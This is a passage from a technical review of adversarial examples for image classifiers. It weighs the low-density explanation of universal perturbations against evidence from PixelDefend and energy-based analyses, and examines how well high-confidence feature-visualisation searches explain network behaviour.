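Data density measures how probable inputs near a point are under the distribution that the data come from, and it does not depend on the classifier. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs, so researchers estimate it with a separate model.

Implicit density comes from the classifier itself. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) that the logits also define a density over inputs, even though the network only learned to tell classes apart:

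$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. It is too hard to compute in practice, but it cancels in the ratio of two inputs' densities. Papers on the subject usually report the energy, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$, which is low where the implicit density is high.

Ordinary training does not make the implicit density match the data density. Adding 100 to every logit for an image does not change the training loss, but it multiplies the image's implicit density by $e^{100}$.

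Activation coverage is about the network's hidden layers. An image is poorly covered if few training images produce similar activations in a given layer. (This is different from the activations themselves being "sparse", which means that most of them are zero.)

A decision region can be large and nearly empty of data, so its volume is different from all of these. In Vadillo and colleagues' speech network, for example, the "silence" region fills nearly the whole input space, but hardly any of it contains anything like a recording. Dohmatob and colleagues' result about randomly shifted balls is also about volume, because it assumes that the inputs of a class fill their region evenly. They conjecture that the result would still hold if the density only stayed above some positive minimum throughout the region, but photographs probably don't meet that condition either.

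### The argument in three steps

The low-density explanation of universal perturbations goes roughly like this:

1. Training penalises mistakes only on training images. It therefore fixes the decision boundary where there are data and leaves it free elsewhere.
2. Where the boundary is free, it can pass very close to the data, on a side where no training images lie.
3. If it passes close on the same side of many images, one vector pointing that way takes them all across.

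A linear classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose that training images differ by only about 0.1 along some direction $u$, and that the logit for "bird" rises by 2 for each unit moved along $u$. Among real images, this weight changes the logit by about 0.2, which hardly affects accuracy, so training does little to correct it. But moving every image by 3 along $u$ adds 6 to its "bird" logit. The classifier then labels as "bird" any image whose top logit was less than 6 above its "bird" logit.

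The low-density argument doesn't explain why a network would be highly sensitive where it had no training data; it establishes only that this is possible. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier, for example, each weight update is a weighted sum of training images. In a direction perpendicular to all of them, the weights keep their starting values, which are usually small and random. The classifier is therefore unconstrained by the data in that direction but not especially sensitive to changes along it.

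In their survey of how training data affect robustness, *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) report two results that might supply one. Izmailov and co-authors showed that models tend to give non-zero weights to features that vary little within each of two classes and have nearly the same average in both, which is close to the example with $u$. Carbone and co-authors showed that when data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, an attacker can use a network's gradients to move inputs at right angles to that surface. Neither result shows that the same direction would work for many inputs.

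### How much does a fixed shift lower the density?

The answer depends heavily on the direction, as a simple distribution shows. Take data from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, so that every coordinate is independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding a vector $v$ changes the log-density of a point $x$ by

$$\log p(x+v) - \log p(x) = -x\cdot v - \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|_2^2$$

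The first term averages to zero over the data, so if $v$ has norm 3, the log-density falls by $9/2 = 4.5$ on average. The log-densities of ordinary points vary much more than this, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000/2}$, or about 22. A detector that flags the 1% of ordinary points with the lowest density would flag less than 2% of the shifted points.

If $v$ lies wholly in directions where the data have a standard deviation of 0.1, a step of 3 is 30 standard deviations, and the log-density falls by $30^2/2 = 450$. The natural variation is still about 22, so the detector would catch almost every shifted point, even though the shift is the same length as before. Even if only 1% of the shift's squared length lies in these directions, the average fall is about 9, twice what it was with none.

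Photographs vary little along many directions because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Images vary a great deal in broad areas of light and dark but very little in the fine differences between neighbouring pixels, and faint noise changes those differences.

For a universal perturbation, there is also a general result. Whatever the data distribution, and whatever the fixed vector $v$,

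$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x+v)\big] \leq \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x)\big]$$

As a function of $x$, $p(x+v)$ is the density of the data distribution shifted by $-v$. By Gibbs' inequality, no density has a higher average logarithm over the data than the data's own density. So, ignoring the clipping of pixel values that leave their legal range, every fixed vector lowers the log-density on average, including vectors that fool no classifier. Showing that a universal perturbation lowers the density would therefore prove little unless it lowers it more than a harmless vector of the same size does.

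Density also depends on how one writes the data down. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a reversible change of coordinates $f$ divides the density at each point by the factor by which $f$ stretches volume there:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Replacing each coordinate in the Gaussian example with its percentile in the data loses no information and leaves every point's label unchanged, but it makes the density the same everywhere, so the fall of 450 disappears. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can give each point any density one likes. "Low density" for an image therefore means low density in terms of pixel values, which are a natural but conventional choice of coordinates.

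### Evidence that adversarial examples have low density

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution. It is the best-known test of this hypothesis.

To estimate data density, they trained a PixelCNN on clean images from CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

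$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They then ranked each new image by density against the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images have a density no higher than the new image's, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. For example, with 50,000 training images and $T = 249$, the p-value is about 0.005. The p-values of images from the same distribution as the training set should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly.

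The attacked images had p-values concentrated near zero, although no pixel value had changed by more than 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the classifier. The effect was clearest for attacks that make larger changes. It was weaker but still significant for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that misleads the classifier.

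*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates* (Gondara, 2017) compared groups of real and attacked images by estimating the ratio of their densities directly. The ratio should be close to 1 if both groups come from the same distribution. For handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, two groups of real images gave about 1.3. Real images compared with attacked ones gave 1.83 when each pixel could change by 0.1, and 20.70 when it could change by 0.3. A change of coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, but the ratio shows only that the two groups differ, not that the attacked images lie where data are rare. Gondara also shrank the perturbations until the ratio was within 0.05 of the one for real images, and they still fooled the model about as well.

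Xiong and colleagues report further evidence from two other groups that low density helps an attacker. A group led by another Zhang chose images that already lay in low-density regions and perturbed them, and the attack succeeded even against models trained on adversarial examples. Zhu and co-authors found that adversarial examples in low-density regions are more likely to transfer to other models, and they designed an attack that both raises the loss and lowers the density. These findings suggest that classifiers are less reliable where data are rare, but neither concerns a perturbation shared by many images.

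### Does restoring the density restore the label?

If low density causes the mistakes, moving the images back to higher-density regions should correct them. Song and colleagues' defence, PixelDefend, does this to images before they reach the classifier, without changing the classifier. It goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 units of the original.

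The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each value by up to 8. FGSM takes one step in the direction of the gradient's signs, and BIM takes several smaller steps. The middle column shows results for feature squeezing, a simpler defence that reduces the number of colours and smooths the image with a filter, without estimating any density.

| Attack | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
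|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| FGSM | 15% | 20% | 46% |
| BIM | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

PixelDefend recovers many of the labels, which fits the low-density hypothesis. But feature squeezing does about as well against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Those attacks move an image only just past the decision boundary, so almost any smoothing might undo them. The FGSM and BIM results are better evidence for the hypothesis, since feature squeezing does little or nothing against either attack. Even there, PixelDefend may have worked because it removed a finely tuned pattern, not because it made the image more probable.

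Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found that the protection fails against a stronger attack. Song and colleagues had tried to attack the classifier and the defence together, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through the long purification process. Uesato and colleagues instead estimated the gradients by finite differences in random directions. This attack cut the accuracy of their version of the defence from 75% to about 10%, so purification had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

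### Random noise lands there too

An appendix to the PixelDefend paper contains some of the strongest evidence against the simple form of the hypothesis. Song and colleagues added random noise of up to 8 units to 10,000 test images and measured density in bits per value, where more bits mean a lower density. The average clean image needs about 3.0 bits per value. Only 175 clean images needed more than 4.5, compared with 9,874 noisy ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an image at 4.5 bits per value has a density $2^{4608}$ times lower than one at 3.0.

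Nearly all the noisy images were therefore in a region with almost no training data. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean images, so low density alone does not make a classifier fail. Lower p-values also did not mean more errors, since the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy to zero with p-values less extreme than the very low ones for random noise.

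Song and colleagues attribute the robustness to noise to the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others. They illustrate this with a deliberately bad classifier that copies the ResNet's answer for images below 4.5 bits and guesses at random above that. They calculate that it would score about 90.6% on clean images but only 11.0% on noisy ones.

This example supports the first step of the argument, since two classifiers can agree on nearly all the data and disagree almost everywhere else. But the step leaves out that something other than the data constrains how real networks behave away from the data. Unlike the bad classifier, they label most noisy images correctly, so their boundary must be far away in most low-density directions and close in only a few.

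Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations fool a network far more often than random vectors of the same norm do. PixelDefend's results on noise make it likely that both kinds of vector move photographs into low-density regions. If so, low density cannot explain the difference.

### Adversarial examples with high density

Low density is not necessary for an attack to succeed either, at least for input-specific attacks. Uesato and colleagues repeated the detection test with their own PixelCNN and a threshold of 4.68 bits per value, which wrongly flagged 1% of natural CIFAR-10 images. The test caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made by an attacker who ignored the detector.

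They then gave the attacker access to the density model. The new attack minimised the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeded the highest other logit, plus a multiple of the image's negative log-likelihood under the PixelCNN. The detector caught none of the resulting images, which fooled the classifier and had a higher likelihood than the natural images they came from. The low density of ordinary adversarial examples therefore seems to be a side effect of how attackers usually make them.

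However, an image can have a higher likelihood and still be atypical. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density is highest at the origin, about 500 above its average, yet almost all the data lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ from the origin. Le Lan and Dinh describe a test that therefore flags points whose log-density is unusually far above or below the average. Such a test might catch some of Uesato and colleagues' examples, but an attacker who knew about it could aim for an ordinary likelihood instead of a high one.

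A universal perturbation cannot raise the average log-density of the data, as the inequality above shows, although an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image can raise the density every time. An attacker who uses one vector for all images can at best keep the decrease small by choosing a direction in which natural images already vary widely, as in the first Gaussian case. It is an open question whether such a vector can also fool a network on most images.

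### What do the logits imply?

Results for implicit density seem opposite to those for data density. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) attacked ordinary classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), computing a separate perturbation for each image. With changes of up to 8 out of 255, the attacked images had much higher implicit densities than natural images, and more PGD steps raised them further. A threshold on the energy detected 98.4% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.6% false alarms. Natural images from an unfamiliar source, by contrast, tend to have lower implicit densities.

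Much of this follows from the loss that the attack uses. The cross-entropy loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$-\log p_y(x) = \log\sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)} - z_y(x)$$

The first term is the logarithm of the implicit density, up to a constant. An untargeted attack that maximises this loss therefore directly pushes the implicit density up and the correct class's logit down.

An attack can change the label without lowering the implicit density, because the label depends on the differences between logits and the density depends on their overall level. Suppose an image has logits of 5, 3 and 1. If an attack raises the second logit to 15, the label changes and the implicit density rises by a factor of about 19,000. If the attack instead lowers the first logit to −5, the label changes to the same class, but the implicit density falls to less than a seventh of its original value.

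Beadini and Masi confirmed that adversarial examples can mislead a classifier without having unusual energies. When they added a term rewarding high energy to the attack, the new adversarial examples had about the same energies as natural images, and accuracy still fell to zero.

A follow-up study by Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, compared many attacks on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Untargeted PGD sharply raised the density that the network implicitly assigns to its inputs, whereas a targeted attack lowered it. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the difference between logits, left the density indistinguishable from that of natural images. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues stress that the untargeted examples are "more likely" only according to the model, and that such attacks are known to leave the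 data distribution.

Other papers also give reasons not to treat implicit density as data density. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that in a normally trained classifier, real images have high energy and the low-energy region lies away from them. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) places adversarial examples in high-energy areas and says that adversarial training moves them back towards clean images. The 2025 result appears to contradict Beadini and Masi, but the difference may come from the kind of attack, since the 2025 paper's training method is designed to move adversarial examples out of the high-density area.

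Nobody seems to have checked how universal perturbations affect the implicit density, but these results suggest what to expect. A perturbation computed by maximising the average cross-entropy loss should raise it, for the same reason that untargeted PGD does. The loss that Hayes and Danezis used for their generator depends only on the difference between two logits, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the resulting perturbations might barely change the implicit density. If so, two universal perturbations with the same fooling rate could affect the density differently, and neither effect would explain why the perturbations fool the classifier.

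### Are the activations in a sparse region?

A perturbed image could have pixel values typical of the data distribution and still produce activations unlike those of any training image. According to Xiong and colleagues, Pang and co-authors argue that the usual training loss spreads each class's activations too thinly for the network to learn a reliable boundary. Their networks became more robust when they used a loss that gathers each class's activations around a fixed centre. But they also placed the centres as far apart as possible, so the greater distance between classes, rather than higher density, could explain the improvement.

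Feinman and co-authors (2017) tried to detect adversarial examples by combining the density of activations in a network's last hidden layer with a measure of the network's uncertainty. In the comparison that Beadini and Masi cite, this method caught about 92% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false alarm rate. Song and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner later found a way around it. As with pixel density, ordinary adversarial examples look unusual, but an attacker can design them to look normal.

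Images altered by the same universal perturbation may have activations that are densely clustered rather than sparse. Zhang and colleagues found that a universal perturbation influences most of a network's later layers more than the image does, which should make the activations of different perturbed images more alike. This does not show that training images produce activations like these. Testing that would require a layer-by-layer comparison between the activations of images that a perturbation causes the network to label "brain coral" and those of real photographs of brain coral.

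### Is the shared direction off the data?

The third step of the argument is that many inputs cross the boundary in a shared direction that leads away from the data. There is good evidence that inputs share directions, but less evidence that these directions lead away from the data. Jetley and colleagues found that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify ordinary images. Images must vary along these directions, because otherwise the directions could not help tell them apart.

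Images can vary little along a direction that is still useful for classifying them. Suppose that images vary along $u$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that birds are on average 0.1 higher than other images. A network can learn to use this difference. A step of 3 along $u$ is thirty times as large, and it moves the image far from any real one. The density there is very low, but the network classifies the image as a bird because of something it learned from the data, not because training left the boundary unconstrained there. This explanation is close to the non-robust features account. A low measured density would fit both this explanation and the one based on an unconstrained boundary.

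A limited literature search found no study that measures data density, implicit density or activation coverage for universal perturbations. The search did not cover 2025 and 2026 systematically, so newer measurements may exist.

To test whether low density causes the fooling, researchers could first measure how much a universal perturbation and random vectors of the same size lower the log-density. They could also choose random vectors that lower it by as much as the universal perturbation does and compare the fooling rates. If these random vectors still fooled few images, low density could not be the main cause. Another test would adapt Uesato and colleagues' attack by adding a penalty for lost likelihood to the average loss over the base set. If a single vector could then fool most images while lowering the log-density by no more than it naturally varies between photographs, universal perturbations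 would not need low density.

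## How do methods that search for high-confidence inputs work?

High-confidence search starts from noise or a blank image, so it needs no photographs. It changes all the pixels, as much as necessary, until the network gives one chosen class a very high score. Researchers use it to see what a network has learned about a class and to show how confidently a network can classify images that depict nothing.

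For a target class $t$, the search tries to solve

$$\max_{x}\ z_t(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The penalty $R$ is large for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it affects the search. With $\lambda = 0$, the search can return any image, however unnatural. Researchers usually use gradient ascent to change the pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex, so the search may find only a local maximum, and different starting images can lead to different results. The same procedure can maximise a hidden unit's activation instead of a logit. Researchers call the resulting pictures feature visualisations.

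### Drawing a class by gradient ascent

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this search to a network trained on ImageNet, with the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the image as the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image for their network, and added that average back at the end.

In a linear classifier, the search has an exact solution. The image that maximises $w_t \cdot x + b_t - \lambda\|x\|_2^2$ is

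$$x = \frac{w_t}{2\lambda}$$

The resulting image shows the class's weights, and the penalty only sets its contrast. Without the penalty, the score would have no maximum, because doubling the contrast would always raise it. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the image builds up over many steps. Simonyan and colleagues obtained images that combined several aspects of a class's appearance, with recognisable fragments such as dog faces and fox ears.

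They maximised the target class's logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the logits of the others. Suppose the target class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 5. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises the target's probability from about 5% to 95%, although the image contains no more evidence for the target than before. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

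Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better pictures from logits in *Feature Visualization*. Another possible reason they mention is that the softmax function makes the optimisation harder.

### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, wanted to know whether images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence would look like that class. They mostly used evolutionary search. Their algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images at random, mutates it and uses the network to score the result for all classes. The mutated image replaces the current best in every class where it scores higher.

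The evolutionary search used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts out random and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and evolution changes that network. The indirect encoding tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns, and people had already used it to evolve recognisable pictures.

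The table shows the median confidence for LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Hardly any of the images were recognisable. Direct encoding was much less effective on AlexNet, but for 45 of the classes it still produced images resembling television static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images that reached 99.99% confidence. An $\ell_2$ penalty made these images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

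The patterned images still had some features of their target classes. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. A search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the others, so it need not produce a whole object. Many of the images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned local features better than the overall structure of objects.

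They also retrained the networks with an extra class for such images, to make the networks reject them. Fifteen rounds of this did not protect LeNet. On AlexNet, a single round reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also assigned the extra class to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had evolved with the same encoding. It had apparently learned to detect the encoding's style, which may not help against images made in another way.

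Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis was that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so a class's decision region can be much larger than the part its training images occupy. A search can then reach points in the region that are far from both the boundary and the training images. They did not measure either distance.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result that supports part of this picture. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. In a ReLU network, the confidence eventually approaches 100%. The proof depends on the network being piecewise linear:

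1. Wherever the same ReLU units are active, the network is a single linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of active units, so the input space consists of finitely many regions, and each of these is convex.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a ray. If the ray left a convex region and came back, the part in between would also have to lie in that region, so it cannot come back. It therefore enters a last region and stays there.
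3. In the last region, each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$, namely $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
4. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ eventually overtakes the rest. Its lead keeps growing in proportion to $\alpha$, so its probability tends to 1.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weight vectors $v_k$ in a region, which is very likely in a trained network. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the top logit leads each of the others by $0.5\alpha$. Changing only the input's scale $\alpha$ then raises the confidence from about 15% at $\alpha = 1$ to 94% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 20$.

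Images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on ordinary networks. In one, they multiplied uniform random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. In the other, they started from smoothed noise and changed each value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible in any class. The percentages are average confidences.

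| Training data | Real test images | Smoothed noise | Smoothed noise after the search | Median scaling factor for uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 |

The scaled images mostly had illegal pixel values, but even after these were clipped to the legal range, the network had more than 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of the images on each of the four datasets. Scaling by a factor of 8.1 and then clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network was nearly certain about images that were mostly white.

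High confidence therefore does not indicate high data density. The noise found by the search had no structure resembling the training images, yet the networks were more confident about it than about real images. Outside the legal range, the data density is zero, and the theorem shows that confidence there can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which behave differently. Their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training image, so far from all the data, every logit is close to zero and all classes have nearly equal probability.

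### Making the pictures more natural

A picture of noise is of little use for learning what a network responds to in photographs. Olah and colleagues report that an unconstrained search produces high-frequency patterns, fine textures that change from pixel to pixel. They suspect that these patterns come partly from how convolutional networks shrink an image between layers. The layers that do this leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and gradient ascent adds these to the picture.

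One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also weakens real edges. Another is to restrict the search to pictures that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results but makes it hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

Olah and colleagues relied on random transformations. At each step, they shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before computing the gradient. The search then in effect maximises an average over transformations $T$:

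$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[z_t(T(x))\big]$$

This helps because a one-pixel shift changes fine patterns much more than broad shapes. The shift swaps the light and dark squares of a fine checkerboard, so a checkerboard that raises the logit in one position may lower it in the next, and its average effect is small. The same shift hardly changes a broad shape such as a dog's head.

They also changed the coordinates of the search. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves, and scaled each frequency to match its strength in natural images. Let $x = Ac$, where $c$ holds the coefficients and $A$ scales them and turns them into pixels. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to $c$ is $A^\top g$, and a step of size $\eta$ moves the image by

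$$\Delta x = \eta A A^\top g$$

This multiplies the part of $g$ at each frequency by the square of that frequency's scale. In photographs, the strength of a wave falls roughly in proportion to its frequency, so a pattern ten times finer grows about a hundred times more slowly. (This holds for plain gradient ascent. The team used an optimiser called Adam, which also rescales the steps.)

The change of coordinates alters the path of the search but not which images score highest. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change merely speeds up the search or leads it to different local maxima. They ran the search for 2,560 steps, and the score was still rising when they tried many more.

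Researchers still use this method. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with an $\ell_2$ penalty and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. It applies them to features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a classifier's activations.

### Do the pictures explain how a network handles photographs?

A convincing-looking picture can still be a poor guide to what the network does with ordinary inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by modifying networks so that the pictures were unrelated to the networks' behaviour on photographs.

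One modification, which they call a fooling circuit, replaces a unit $F$ that responds to feathers with a unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut in feature visualisation. It uses an existing doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

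Because the constant $k$ is large, the first term is zero for a photograph, where $E = 1$, and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The small classifier's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that looks much like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time. Replacing every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 in this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

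A second modification doesn't need such a classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero unless their input is stronger than anything photographs produce. Feature visualisations usually produce such inputs, so the added units determined the result of the search. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

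Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. A company could in principle do this to mislead an outside auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues intended the tricks mainly as a proof of concept. They then examined an unmodified Inception-V1 network.

If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the team computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations, which compares how the units rank by activation. They rescaled the scores so that 1 was the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the average between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a "cat" visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of something else, such as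 a pizza, would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

This is stronger evidence against the visualisations than the fooling circuit is, because nobody had manipulated the network. But it covers only one network and one visualisation method, and another method might do better. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that passing the test would not be enough, since two inputs can activate similar units and still mislead in other ways.

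They also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, is generally not enough to predict its values elsewhere. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = ax_1 + (1-a)x_2$, with both pixels between 0 and 1 and $a$ strictly between 0 and 1. Whatever $a$ is, the maximum is 1, at $(1, 1)$, and the minimum is 0, at $(0, 0)$. But $f(1, 0) = a$, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. Since this happens even with a linear function of two pixels, a perfect search cannot guarantee that we understand a neural network.

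The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that the pictures usually mislead. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that a test set has the same weakness, because two models can perform identically on it and differ on some future input. That is true, but accuracy on a random test set allows a statistical estimate for similar inputs, which one extreme image cannot provide.

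### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow's main answer was a new search method, designed to produce pictures that the network processes more like photographs. They call the pictures prototypes. The method has four parts:

1. It starts from random pixel values and first adjusts them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability. The search for the target class therefore starts from an image that does not already favour some other class.
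2. It then raises the target class's logit by minimising a loss equal to minus that logit.
3. It adds a high-frequency loss, which penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. At each step it applies a random affine transformation, which here means rescaling the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotating it by up to 180 degrees and shifting it by up to half its width and height.

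These transformations are much larger than those Olah and colleagues used. The method also adjusts pixels directly, because Tagade and Rumbelow found that adjusting Fourier coefficients gave less representative pictures. The search takes 512 steps.

For the test, they generated prototypes for 11 random ImageNet classes on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They averaged each layer's activations over 100 photographs of the class, then measured how far the activations for the prototype and for the individual photographs were from this average. By $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences, the prototypes were closer to the average than the photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers (82.1%) and in 150 of InceptionV1's 223 (67.2%).

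They also computed the Spearman correlation with the same average. These are the means over all layers:

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On three example classes in ResNet-18, prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61, while pictures made with a public implementation of Olah and colleagues' method scored between 0.22 and 0.33. The unnatural activations that Geirhos and colleagues measured therefore seem to depend partly on how one runs the search, not only on maximising a logit.

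But every photograph of a flute has its own background, lighting and angle, which move its activations away from the average. A picture without such details could be closer to the average than any photograph and still be unlike all of them. Similarly, hardly any data lie near the average of the thousand-dimensional Gaussian described earlier.

Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their settings in a way that favoured a good result. They tried 125 combinations of transformations on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest Spearman similarity to photographs, the same measure they later reported. This is less of a concern because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the best five combinations scored almost the same, from 0.560 to 0.564. The InceptionV1 result is also some evidence that the settings work beyond ResNet-18.

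Still, the evidence comes from 11 classes and two networks that were already old in 2023. Both authors work for a company, Leap Laboratories, and were testing their own method. They acknowledge that the method does not deal with fooling circuits, so a tampered network could still produce a misleading prototype.

They then tested whether they could use prototypes to predict mistakes. The ResNet-18 prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would do worse on gowns worn by darker-skinned people. On 50 photographs of each group, accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with groups this small.

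The "mortarboard" prototype had a much weaker face than the "academic gown" prototype, which suggested that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was visible. This second prediction did better than the first. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 5% to 25%. Such predictions directly test whether a picture helps explain the network's behaviour on photographs, which cannot be established from similar activations alone.

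### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers support using these pictures cautiously. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searched for images that match a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations meant to represent a concept such as "boat". Maximising the match alone often produced high-frequency artefacts similar to those in adversarial examples. Adding random transformations produced images with exaggerated features closely related to the concept, though they could still be hard to interpret.

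*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the search to a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, every run produced something face-like, but the clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation. The paper recommends comparing several runs by eye instead of picking the highest score. It also warns that the optimised images drive the model beyond anything in natural data, so they may reflect adversarial features of the model rather than what the brain region encodes.

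Researchers have also begun to check internal activations in other explanation methods. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this for attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network's answer depends on. A common test inserts the marked pixels step by step and records how quickly the target class's score rises. The paper compares the activations during this test with those for the original image, and treats a high score with very different activations as one sign that the network is reaching the answer in a different way. It also checks whether the map can produce the target class from an entirely black image, which is close to what a high-confidence search does.

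## How do universal perturbations compare with high-confidence search?

Both methods leave the network's weights alone and change its input. To send many inputs to a class $t$, an attacker computes a universal perturbation by solving

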